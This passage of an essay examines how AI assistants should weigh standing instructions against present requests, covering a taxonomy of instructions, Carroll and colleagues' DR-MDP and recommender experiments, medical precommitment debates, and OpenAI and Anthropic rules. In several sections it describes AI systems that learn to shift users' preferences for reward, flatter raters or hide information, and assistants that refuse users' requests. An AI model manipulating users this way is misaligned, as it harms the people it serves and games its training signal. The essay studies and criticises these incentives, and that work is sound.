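Other changes are temporary, such as a broken leg that keeps a user from cycling. STALE tests only whether the assistant stops planning around the bike, so a system that deleted its record of the user's love of cycling would pass. The researchers would also have to ask for a commute plan after the leg had healed to find out whether the system had understood that the change was temporary.

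## Standing instructions against present requests

Even an assistant that noticed every change in a user's preferences would have to decide what to do when two of her instructions conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard what she said before and help her order fast food.

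Better memory wouldn't solve this problem. Both of Alice's instructions are clear, and she remembers the earlier one, since she asks the assistant to disregard it. She may have changed her mind about her diet, or this may be the kind of evening she was worried about when she gave the earlier instruction. Carroll and colleagues say it may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect the autonomy of "current Alice".

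The assistant has less reason to hesitate when the vegetarian asks for lamb in June, because she never told it to resist her later requests.

### Four kinds of standing instruction

People give standing instructions for different purposes, which affect what the assistant should do when a later request conflicts with one. There are at least four kinds:

- A default covers the occasions when the user doesn't specify what she wants.
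- A rule covers every occasion of a certain type until the user makes an exception or withdraws it.
- A permission lets the assistant act without asking.
- A precommitment is an instruction by which a person tries to bind their own later choices.

Suppose a user writes at half past eleven on a Tuesday, "Order me a burger and fries for lunch." The right response depends on what she told the assistant earlier.

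| Earlier instruction | Kind | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose healthy places when you order for me." | Default | Order the burger, and keep the default for next time. |
| "No fast food on the family account." | Rule | Mention the rule, in case she has forgotten it. Order if she wants to make an exception. |
| "Order my usual salad at noon without asking." | Permission | Order the burger and skip today's salad. |
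| "If I ask for fast food, refuse." | Precommitment | Don't simply order it, because she gave the instruction with this request in mind. |

An assistant that treats a default as a precommitment will argue with the user about everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch. The opposite mistake makes a precommitment useless, because a later request overrides it just when she needs it to hold.

Memory systems can easily lose this distinction. Any of the four instructions might be stored as "User avoids fast food", and even the original words can be ambiguous. "Only vegetarian suggestions from now on" sounds like a default or a rule, but someone who said it the morning after a lapse might have meant it as a precommitment. When the kind of instruction is unclear, the assistant should probably assume a default, because users who want more resistance can ask for it, and an assistant that inferred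 precommitments from people's behaviour would be giving itself the power to refuse their requests.

Memory systems that always prioritize the newest information, such as Zep, have a particular problem with precommitments. If such a system treated Alice's instruction to refuse her fast food like any other fact, her later request for fast food would cancel it. A system can avoid this by storing a user's preferences separately from her instructions about them.

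### The argument that the latest word wins

The simplest policy is to follow whatever the user said last. The argument for it goes as follows:

1. An assistant may act for a user only with her authority.
2. Only the user as she is now can authorise an act now.
3. Her present request is the best evidence of what she wills now.
4. Therefore, when a present request conflicts with an earlier instruction, the assistant should follow the request.

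This policy is right most of the time. It lets the vegetarian order lamb without explaining that her uncle is visiting. Few people would dispute the premise that an assistant needs its user's authority, so the argument depends on the claims about authorisation and evidence.

The claim about authorisation is too strong if taken literally. It would prevent an assistant from paying a user's rent while she was asleep, because she gave that authority earlier. A more plausible version is that an authorisation lasts until the user withdraws it, which she can do at any time. This version still supports the conclusion in Alice's case, since she is withdrawing her instruction.

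A craving doesn't seem to take away a user's authority to override an earlier instruction. Someone who badly wants fries is still entitled to buy them, and if strong desires cancelled people's authority, they would lose control of many of the decisions they care about most. Intoxication is different. If a drunk user asks her assistant at two in the morning to send $5,000 to a former partner, a good friend in its place would stall, whether or not she had left instructions. In many countries, courts can set aside a contract if one party was too drunk to understand it. But an assistant usually has only the text and time of a message to judge whether the user is drunk, and sober people also make plenty of typing mistakes, for example when they're on a bus.

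The claim about authorisation is harder to defend when the user foresaw her own weakness. Alice was competent when she gave her instruction, and she decided then that a later request for fast food shouldn't count as a reason to order it. If she can authorise a payment in advance, it's not obvious why she can't also decide in advance how to withdraw an instruction. Gamblers already make this kind of decision when they sign up to GAMSTOP, the British scheme for excluding oneself from online gambling. They choose a minimum period and can't cancel before it ends, even though they may be competent when they ask to be let back in. Anyone who thinks the latest request should always prevail has to object to such schemes.

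Alice's request is excellent evidence that she wants fast food tonight, but much weaker evidence that she has stopped wanting to be healthier. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between people's desires and their desires about which desires should move them. Alice can want a burger and also want not to act on that desire. If she is drunk, the request may be poor evidence even of what she would want an hour later.

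By Bayes' rule, requests that the user foresaw are also weak evidence of a change of mind. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Alice still stands by her instruction, and that if she has abandoned it, she asks for fast food on 60% of evenings.

- If she is rarely tempted and asks on only 3% of evenings while she stands by the instruction, a request cuts the probability that she stands by it from 80% to 17%.
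- If she is often tempted and asks on 30% of evenings while she stands by it, a request cuts the probability only to 67%.

Alice gave the instruction because she expected to be tempted, so the 67% figure is closer to her situation. Her reasons for the request would be better evidence than the request itself. "My doctor has taken me off the diet" is a good sign that the instruction is out of date, while "just this once" suggests that it still applies.

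The assistant may also have influenced the request. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant that its developers trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her original wishes and supports her routine unhealthy eating, and in the end she is truly satisfied. An assistant that always followed her latest request could defend each of those orders by pointing out that she had asked for it. That defence treats a request as evidence of what the user wants, but here the assistant helped to create the want, and its training gave it an incentive to influence her. It is difficult to find a formal objective that removes such incentives without creating other problems.

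### Precommitment and the guard objection

Even if a request doesn't prove that Alice has changed her mind, the assistant may still be right to grant it. The case for refusing is that people often want help resisting choices they can foresee making. They give a friend their car keys before a party, or put savings where they can't reach them for a year. These arrangements are useful because they still hold when the person wants to get out of them. An assistant that always gave way couldn't help Alice keep to her diet when she was tempted to break it. She also knows her own cravings far better than the assistant does, so there is a good argument that respecting her autonomy includes respecting her plan for dealing with them.

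The objection to enforcing a standing instruction is that it makes the assistant a guard over its user. A friend who takes a drunk person's car keys can see how drunk she is and gives them back in the morning, but an assistant might handle someone's messages, payments and shopping for years. If Alice has told it to refuse her burger orders whatever she says, nothing she tells it later can change its response. Her doctor may have changed her diet, or she may be stuck at an airport at midnight with only the burger counter open. If the assistant does allow exceptions, she has to persuade her own software to let her order dinner, and it has to judge whether her excuses are true.

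Sometimes the present request is wiser than the standing instruction. Suppose a user with an eating disorder tells her assistant to refuse any food order over 400 calories. Some weeks later, she is hungry and asks for a pizza. Her request is the healthy choice, but an assistant that honoured every precommitment would refuse it and enforce a rule that came from her illness.

How much this matters depends on what the assistant controls. Alice can open a delivery app and order the burger herself in a minute or two, so a refusal does little more than delay her. That makes it less alarming, but also less useful to her. If the assistant controlled her only means of payment, a refusal would be a serious restriction.

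The assistant could resist more mildly by reminding Alice of her reasons in her own words, or by agreeing with her in advance that any withdrawal takes effect the next day. With a delay, she keeps the authority to end the arrangement. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably still feel the same way at breakfast, whereas a craving may well have passed. For tonight's dinner, a 24-hour delay is the same as a refusal, so Alice should choose the length of the delay and be able to set it to zero. A precommitment should also have an end date, because it can go stale like any other stored preference.

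The one kind of precommitment an assistant shouldn't accept at all is an instruction to act even if the user later says no. Suppose a user writes, "Send my resignation letter on Friday, even if I tell you not to," and on Friday morning she tells it not to. The assistant shouldn't send the letter, because sending it wrongly could leave her without a job. Wrongly refusing to order a burger is less serious, because she can buy one herself.

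### Margo's advance directive

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a similar conflict in medicine for more than thirty years. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed painting, peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and reading mystery novels, though she jumped between pages at random. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. For example, she might catch pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

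Dworkin argued that respecting Margo's autonomy meant following the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests in living the kind of life one thinks is good. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so the decision she made while competent still applies, even though she enjoys her life now.

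The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that many people live day to day without thinking about their life as a whole. Healthy people also know little about what dementia is like, so a directive may rest on a mistake that the patient can no longer correct. Dresser thought doctors should give more weight to the interests of the patient in front of them, and Margo seems to be enjoying her life.

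Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between these two in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can no longer plan their lives but can still value things. On her account, valuing something means more than wanting it, because people who value something think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their sense of their own worth often depends on it. If a patient can still value things, carers should respect her present values and help her act on them, even when they conflict with earlier instructions. For patients who can no longer value things, Jaworska's argument leaves more room for Dworkin's conclusion.

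Dworkin's argument supports ordering the food Alice asks for, though it might seem to support refusing. Margo's directive stands only as long as she can't make a new decision of the same kind, and Alice can make one. Alice can also tell her assistant the next day whether it did the right thing, while Margo will never be able to tell her doctors.

Dresser's point about ignorance partly applies here. Someone who gives a strict instruction in January may not know what it will be like to follow it in June. But unlike a healthy person imagining dementia, Alice has probably had plenty of cravings before, and she can revise the instruction if she was wrong.

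Jaworska's distinction between values and desires could help an assistant interpret what a user says. "I've decided that eating out with my friends matters more to me than the diet" expresses a value, and it is good evidence that the instruction is out of date. "I need fries" expresses only a desire. But the assistant shouldn't require users to express a value before it does what they ask. Jaworska was asking which patients can still make decisions that deserve respect. Alice's ability to make such decisions isn't in doubt, so she is entitled to act on a mere desire.

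### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Alice's instruction resembles a self-binding directive more than it resembles Margo's directive. Someone with bipolar disorder writes a self-binding directive while she is well, asking doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. Dutch law provides for these directives. Unlike Margo, the patient will probably recover and be able to judge whether the treatment was right.

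There is good evidence that many patients support self-binding directives. In *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed the directives, 12% rejected them and the rest were ambivalent. Among the supporters, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Some who rejected the directives defended their thinking during episodes as valid or thought the directives might violate their human rights.

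These respondents chose to take part in an online survey, and endorsing the idea of a directive isn't the same as having lived with one. The larger problem for this comparison is that most supporters said they wanted protection from the way their illness changes their thinking, which they know from experience. Alice's appetite isn't an illness, so the survey can't show whether people want software to hold them to a diet.

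Psychiatry also has safeguards that an assistant lacks. Clinicians can examine the patient, and a court or an independent doctor can review their decisions. An assistant would have to judge a user's state of mind from her messages, and nobody would check its judgment. If it wrongly decided that she wasn't competent, it would refuse a competent person's request.

The comparison is most useful for users who do have such episodes. Suppose a user with bipolar disorder worries about overspending when she is manic. If she tells the assistant to block large purchases "when I'm manic", it has to diagnose her. She could instead tell it to hold until noon any purchase over $500 made between midnight and 6 a.m. The assistant would then only have to check the price and the time. She might sometimes have to wait for something she needs, but she can predict when the instruction will apply and change it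 while she is well. Alice could similarly ask for a delay on food orders after 10 p.m.

### Stale permissions and stale restrictions

Any of these instructions can go stale, but some do more damage than others. Suppose a user tells her assistant in January, "Send the monthly sales figures to Tom without asking me." In May, Tom leaves for a competitor, and on 1 June the assistant sends him the figures. The user may not find out for weeks, and she can't get the figures back.

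If she had instead said, "Never send the figures to anyone without asking me", and no longer needed this precaution, the assistant would ask her an unnecessary question. She would notice immediately and could drop the restriction in her reply. Suppose sending the figures to a competitor costs $10,000, an unnecessary question wastes $1 of her attention, and either instruction has a 5% chance of being stale. The expected loss from staleness is then $500 each time the assistant uses the permission and five cents each time it follows the restriction.

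Some stale permissions do little harm. If an assistant acts on an old permission to reorder coffee, the user loses only the price of a bag. A stale restriction can do lasting harm if the user can't see its effects. It can also be dangerous in an emergency, for example if an old instruction never to call at night stops the assistant from reporting a smoke alarm.

Even so, an assistant should usually need less evidence to become more cautious than to become less cautious. If the user says, "Hold off on emails this week", the assistant should suspend its permission to write to Tom, even though she may not have been thinking of him. If she remarks that Tom is doing great work, the assistant shouldn't treat that as permission to send him anything. For the same reason, a precommitment to refuse is less worrying than a precommitment to act, though the case of the user with the eating disorder shows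 that refusing isn't always safe.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version (2025) ranked instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Within the same level, a later message superseded an earlier one that it contradicted or made irrelevant. When it was hard to tell whether a user had changed the subject, the model was to assume that the earlier context still applied if that was plausible, taking into account the time between messages.

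This is close to the latest-word policy, but OpenAI wrote it for messages within a conversation, and a standing instruction may be months old. The same version distinguished between defaults that users had to override explicitly and guidelines that contextual cues or the user's history could override. This resembles the difference between a rule and a default in the burger example, except that these instructions came from OpenAI rather than the user.

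OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking of instructions remains fundamentally the same.

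Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of the new examples, which is very close to Alice's case. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate dessert. The model should ask a simple question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, presumably because the instruction wasn't meant to prevent that kind of order. Lamb for a visiting uncle is a similar case, if the assistant knows about the uncle.

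OpenAI therefore treats the instruction about sweets much like a rule. This seems sensible when the user's intention is unclear, and it keeps the assistant from policing the user. But it does little to protect someone who asked for help with impulses, because a person with a craving can easily answer yes to one question. Alice would get less help than she wanted, since she asked the assistant to refuse.

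The revised document also limits how a model may use its own view of a user's long-term interests. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that a user might later regret an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves their "deeper commitments". The model can raise such points and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Alice's precommitment differs from an assistant's guess that she will regret the burger because she made that earlier decision herself, even if she now wants to reverse it.

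According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when a user asks for help comparing job offers, the model may rely on priorities they have mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them.

OpenAI is stricter about permissions. In one example reported by Clubic, a user has allowed ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop in a case involving bank details. A request to pay into a new account is a familiar sign of invoice fraud, and someone who approved routine payments probably wasn't thinking of it. In another example, ChatGPT has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip to London, and it must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

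Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so offer little guidance for difficult cases. That criticism seems fair for the dessert example, where little is at stake. The right response would be less clear if a user who had asked for help to stop gambling wanted to deposit $2,000 and answered yes to the question. Infobae also notes OpenAI's warning that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

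Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims can conflict in Alice's case, because her health is a deep interest but what she eats tonight is her decision.

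Anthropic sees a place for firm rules when mistakes would be severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. This guidance is about Claude's own conduct, but people have much the same reasons for binding themselves. Alice doesn't trust her judgment when she is hungry, and the food delivery company that sends her a discount code at ten in the evening is trying to take advantage of that.

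## Formal objectives for serving a user who changes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules can leave hard cases to the model's judgment, but a formal training objective can't. Developers train a model by scoring some outcomes higher than others, and those scores have to come from somebody's preferences. When a user's preferences change, the developers have to decide whether to score outcomes by what she used to want, what she wants now or what she will want later.

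The standard framework for this kind of training, the Markov decision process, avoids the choice by assuming that what the user wants never changes. Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption in the paper that introduced Alice. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as whether the user has a dinner reservation.
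- Θ is the set of states of mind the user could be in. Each one, written θ, determines how she would judge what the system does.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward, a number for how good that step is in the eyes of a user in state of mind θ.

In a DR-MDP, the system's actions can change θ, and a user in one state of mind can judge steps that happen when she is in another. For example, a vegetarian can have views about the steaks she ate last year and those she might eat if she lapses.

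θ covers more than preferences. It includes beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards from people can't reliably separate them. A user may therefore have a different θ before and after dinner without having changed her mind about anything.

A single reward function could treat θ as one more fact about the world, which might seem simpler. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either assumes each step should be judged by the user's state of mind at that step or leaves open which state of mind to use.

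### When no policy suits every version of the user

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the user could come to have:

$$\nexists\,\pi\ \text{such that}\ \ \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\ \ \text{for all}\ \theta\in\Theta$$

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards.

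The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. These are his rewards for a single step:

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

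Bob initially wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants the system always to show them to him. No policy can satisfy both preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

### Scoring by current or initial preferences

One option is to score each step by the user's state of mind at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 on the first, when he still dislikes them, and gains 100 on each later one:

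$$U_{\text{show}}=-100+100(H-1)=100H-200,\qquad U_{\text{nothing}}=10H$$

Over two steps, doing nothing earns more real-time reward than showing Bob conspiracy theories, by 20 to 0. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns more, by 100 to 30, and the gap keeps growing, so the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Real-time reward therefore creates an influence incentive, which is a reason to change what Bob wants instead of serving it. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come close to using this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

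Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this result, as long as he starts with his original outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. Even if he returned to his original outlook, the system would try to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system regularly might not help, because a user it has kept in one state of mind will express the same preferences again.

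They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. If the developers train the chatbot on his initial preferences, it will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

An assistant with persistent memory can make either mistake. Always following the January record of a user's diet would mean scoring her meals by her initial preferences, while always following her latest request would be closer to optimizing real-time reward. Finding out whether stored preferences really hold users back requires empirical evidence, which the DR-MDP can't provide.

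Carroll and colleagues give another example, Diana, with exactly the same rewards and transitions between states as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even on days when she is tired. Most people would trust the original Bob, but many would trust the energetic Diana, who corresponds to Bob the conspiracy theorist. If those intuitions are right, a formula that uses only the rewards and transitions will give the wrong result for either Bob or Diana, because its inputs are the same for both. A fuller description of the two users might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could capture everything relevant in the rewards.

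### The would-be poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

Scoring by Derek's initial preferences favours encouraging him to write and never letting him stop, although he would then rate his life at −10 per step. Scoring by his preferences at each step favours leaving him alone. Neither answer is obviously right, because Derek would end up preferring the other life in either case.

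The case for trusting the earlier Derek is that he never expected poetry to make him happy, so his later unhappiness doesn't prove he made a mistake. Many people accept misery for the sake of work they care about. But the later Derek knows what the life is like, and he is the one who has to live it.

A general rule favouring either self also causes problems in other cases. If the later self always decided, we would have to accept what the system did to Bob, who is content as a conspiracy theorist. A rule that always favoured the earlier self would mean Charlie's chatbot was right to keep encouraging his unhealthy thoughts after he had begun to doubt them.

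### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows the best policy under each one, assuming Bob starts with his original outlook and Derek hasn't yet written anything.

| Objective | What it optimises | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the user's preferences at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | It rewards turning users into people who are easier to please. |
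| Final reward | Every step, by the user's preferences at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | It ignores all earlier objections. |
| Initial reward | Every step, by the user's preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | It can lock in old preferences and make the later user miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him | It gives up on helping users improve on those preferences, and can still change users. |
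| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave the user's preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | It may allow little beyond doing nothing. |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by current preferences | Leave him alone | Encourage him | It ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | The designers have to know which set is correct. |
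| ParetoUD | Policies at least as good as inaction by every possible set of preferences | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Inaction may be the only such policy. |

Under the final reward objective, the best policy oddly encourages Derek to write poetry at every step except the last. Stopping the encouragement then presumably restores his old ambition, so he approves of all the poetry when he judges it at the end. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people rate replies after reading them. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

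Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone, by having the system do nothing. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so both objectives would also leave her on the couch.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, the requirement that a policy be at least as good as inaction under every θ. Among the policies that meet this requirement, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved under one θ without becoming worse under another. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always meets the requirement, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. This is partly unfair, because ParetoUD chooses inaction only when every policy that is better under one θ is worse under another. Suppose an assistant has to book a birthday dinner for a user who may be vegetarian by December. Both versions of her would probably prefer a restaurant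 with good lamb and good vegetarian dishes to having no reservation, so ParetoUD would allow that booking. It would rule out a steakhouse with nothing for vegetarians.

Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, in a simple class of DR-MDPs, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to change the user if her average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. But a system with a horizon so short that it considers only the next click will show clickbait, even though clickbait makes users lose trust in its recommendations. In one constructed example, the system has an incentive to change the user with horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not with shorter or longer ones.

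### Weighting past, present and future selves

Instead of choosing one self as the judge, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should combine the judgments of several. In simplified form, the value of an option a is a weighted sum:

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

U_i(a) is how good option a is according to self i, and w_i is the weight given to that self. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights, though he argues that a person can owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them.

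Suppose Derek, at 40, is deciding whether to leave his job to write poetry. At 20 he wanted security above all. The table gives invented ratings out of ten. The future ratings come from two possible Dereks, the poet and the employee, each rating his own life.

| Self | Weight | Poetry | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
| Present | 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| Future | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |

Poetry scores 0.2 + 4.5 + 0.8 = 5.5, and the job scores 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.4 = 4.7, so Derek should write. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the job scores higher, 5.5 to 4.1. Both sets of weights seem reasonable, and Derek has little basis in the theory for choosing between them.

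Comparing the ratings is just as difficult. A self's preferences stay the same if we double all its ratings, because a utility scale has no natural unit. But if we double the future ratings and keep the original weights, the job wins by 7.1 to 6.3. We could fix the units by scoring each self's best option 1 and its worst 0, but then a self that barely cared about the choice would have as much influence as one that cared a great deal.

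Carroll and colleagues raise a related problem in Bob's case. The original Bob's −100 may understate his objection, since he loses his whole outlook after one step of conspiracy theories. But if he could raise the figure to −1,000, Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues also note that philosophers dispute whether someone's welfare over time is a sum at all.

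Derek may not be able to supply the future ratings either. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand. Other poets could tell Derek how they feel about their lives, but he might turn out differently.

Weighting causes a further problem when an assistant makes the choices, because the assistant can influence which future self exists. Let the original Bob have weight w and the Bob who exists at each step have weight 1 − w. Once the system has converted him, each further step of conspiracy theories is worth −100w + 100(1 − w), compared with 10 for doing nothing. Over a long horizon, converting him is the better policy whenever w is below 0.45. A weighted sum therefore weakens the incentive to influence the user but does not remove it, and the result depends on the choice of w. Pettigrew wrote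 for people deciding about their own lives, and an assistant that set the weights would be making much of the decision for its user.

### Estimating and penalising influence

Developers could also try to measure how much a system influences its users and train it to influence them less. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

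Their method starts with records of what a recommender showed users and what the users chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and an assumed rule turns the estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices. To test a new recommender before anyone uses it, the researchers let it make a recommendation, sample the user's choice from the prediction, add that choice to the history and repeat.

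To judge the resulting changes, Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's choices by the user's preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. They call that last development "natural". For the penalised versions, they trained the recommender to maximise all three scores together:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\Big]$$

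Here r̂ is the engagement that a user with preferences u would get from the item she chose, and the two weights ν were equal to 1. The researchers set up the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which gave a recommender a reason to push everyone towards those tastes. Each simulated history lasted ten steps.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
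|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users would have disliked its choices if they had kept their initial preferences. It had moved most users to the same small range of tastes. The short-sighted recommender did this too, but less strongly, which fits the argument that a short horizon isn't enough to prevent influence.

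The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement with the long-term recommender from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would accept it. The higher scores in the other columns are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to raise them.

Those scores relied on full knowledge of how the simulated users changed, which a company would not have. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged the long-term recommender with their learned model instead, the penalised version still scored higher, with a sum of 15.15 across the three scores against 7.17 for the unpenalised version. The true sums were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the harmful, unpenalised version was about twice the true score. A company that used such estimates to decide whether a system was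 safe to release could easily approve an unsafe one.

"Natural" change is also hard to define for an assistant. A random recommender still shows people something, but an assistant that gave random answers would be useless as a comparison. A user without an assistant might ask her friends or a search engine, which would also influence her.

### Giving up preference satisfaction as the target

The eight objectives all assume that serving a user means satisfying some version of her preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects would agree on, rather than maximise any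 user's preferences.

They also argue that a person's values may not be comparable on a single scale. If Derek's ambition and happiness can't be compared this way, no set of weights can settle his choice, and the assistant's job is to help him think about it.

This approach handles Bob's case well, because a good human assistant wouldn't draw an employer into conspiracy theories, however grateful the employer would be afterwards. Derek's is harder, because people disagree about whether a good assistant would push him to write or leave him in peace. His own preferences seem the natural way to settle this, so they still count as evidence, even if they are no longer the target. The proposal also moves part of the problem to whoever negotiates the standards.

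Kanwal and Tran stay closer to the DR-MDP. In their view, an assistant can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should set limits on how it does so. They let the system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
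- It may change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The constraint on looking back has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob would endorse his conversion once he had become a conspiracy theorist. The limit on influence could prevent the conversion, as could the constraint on factual beliefs if the theories are false.

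Either of Derek's possible lives could break the rule about looking back. As a poet he would wish he had never started, and if the assistant left him alone, he might wish it had encouraged him. The system would then have no acceptable policy unless the developers allowed some regret, and Kanwal and Tran don't say how much.

They leave many other details open, including the baseline and how to measure a change in preferences, and they report no experiments. Their formula for the limit on influence compares average preferences with and without the system. If a system might push a user strongly in either of two opposite directions, the average could stay the same and the system would satisfy the limit. They also concede that inaction is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect an addiction or discrimination, since leaving those preferences alone may do more harm than changing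 them.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A tool that looks up train times would need few safeguards. An assistant that remembers a user for years and chooses her news, restaurants and reading would need many more, including a way to measure how she had changed while using it.

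## Acting on predicted preferences

An assistant that acts before the user asks has to rely on an inferred or forecast preference. She can correct a wrong inference about tonight's dinner the same evening, but if the assistant books her December birthday dinner in June, nobody can check the forecast for six months.

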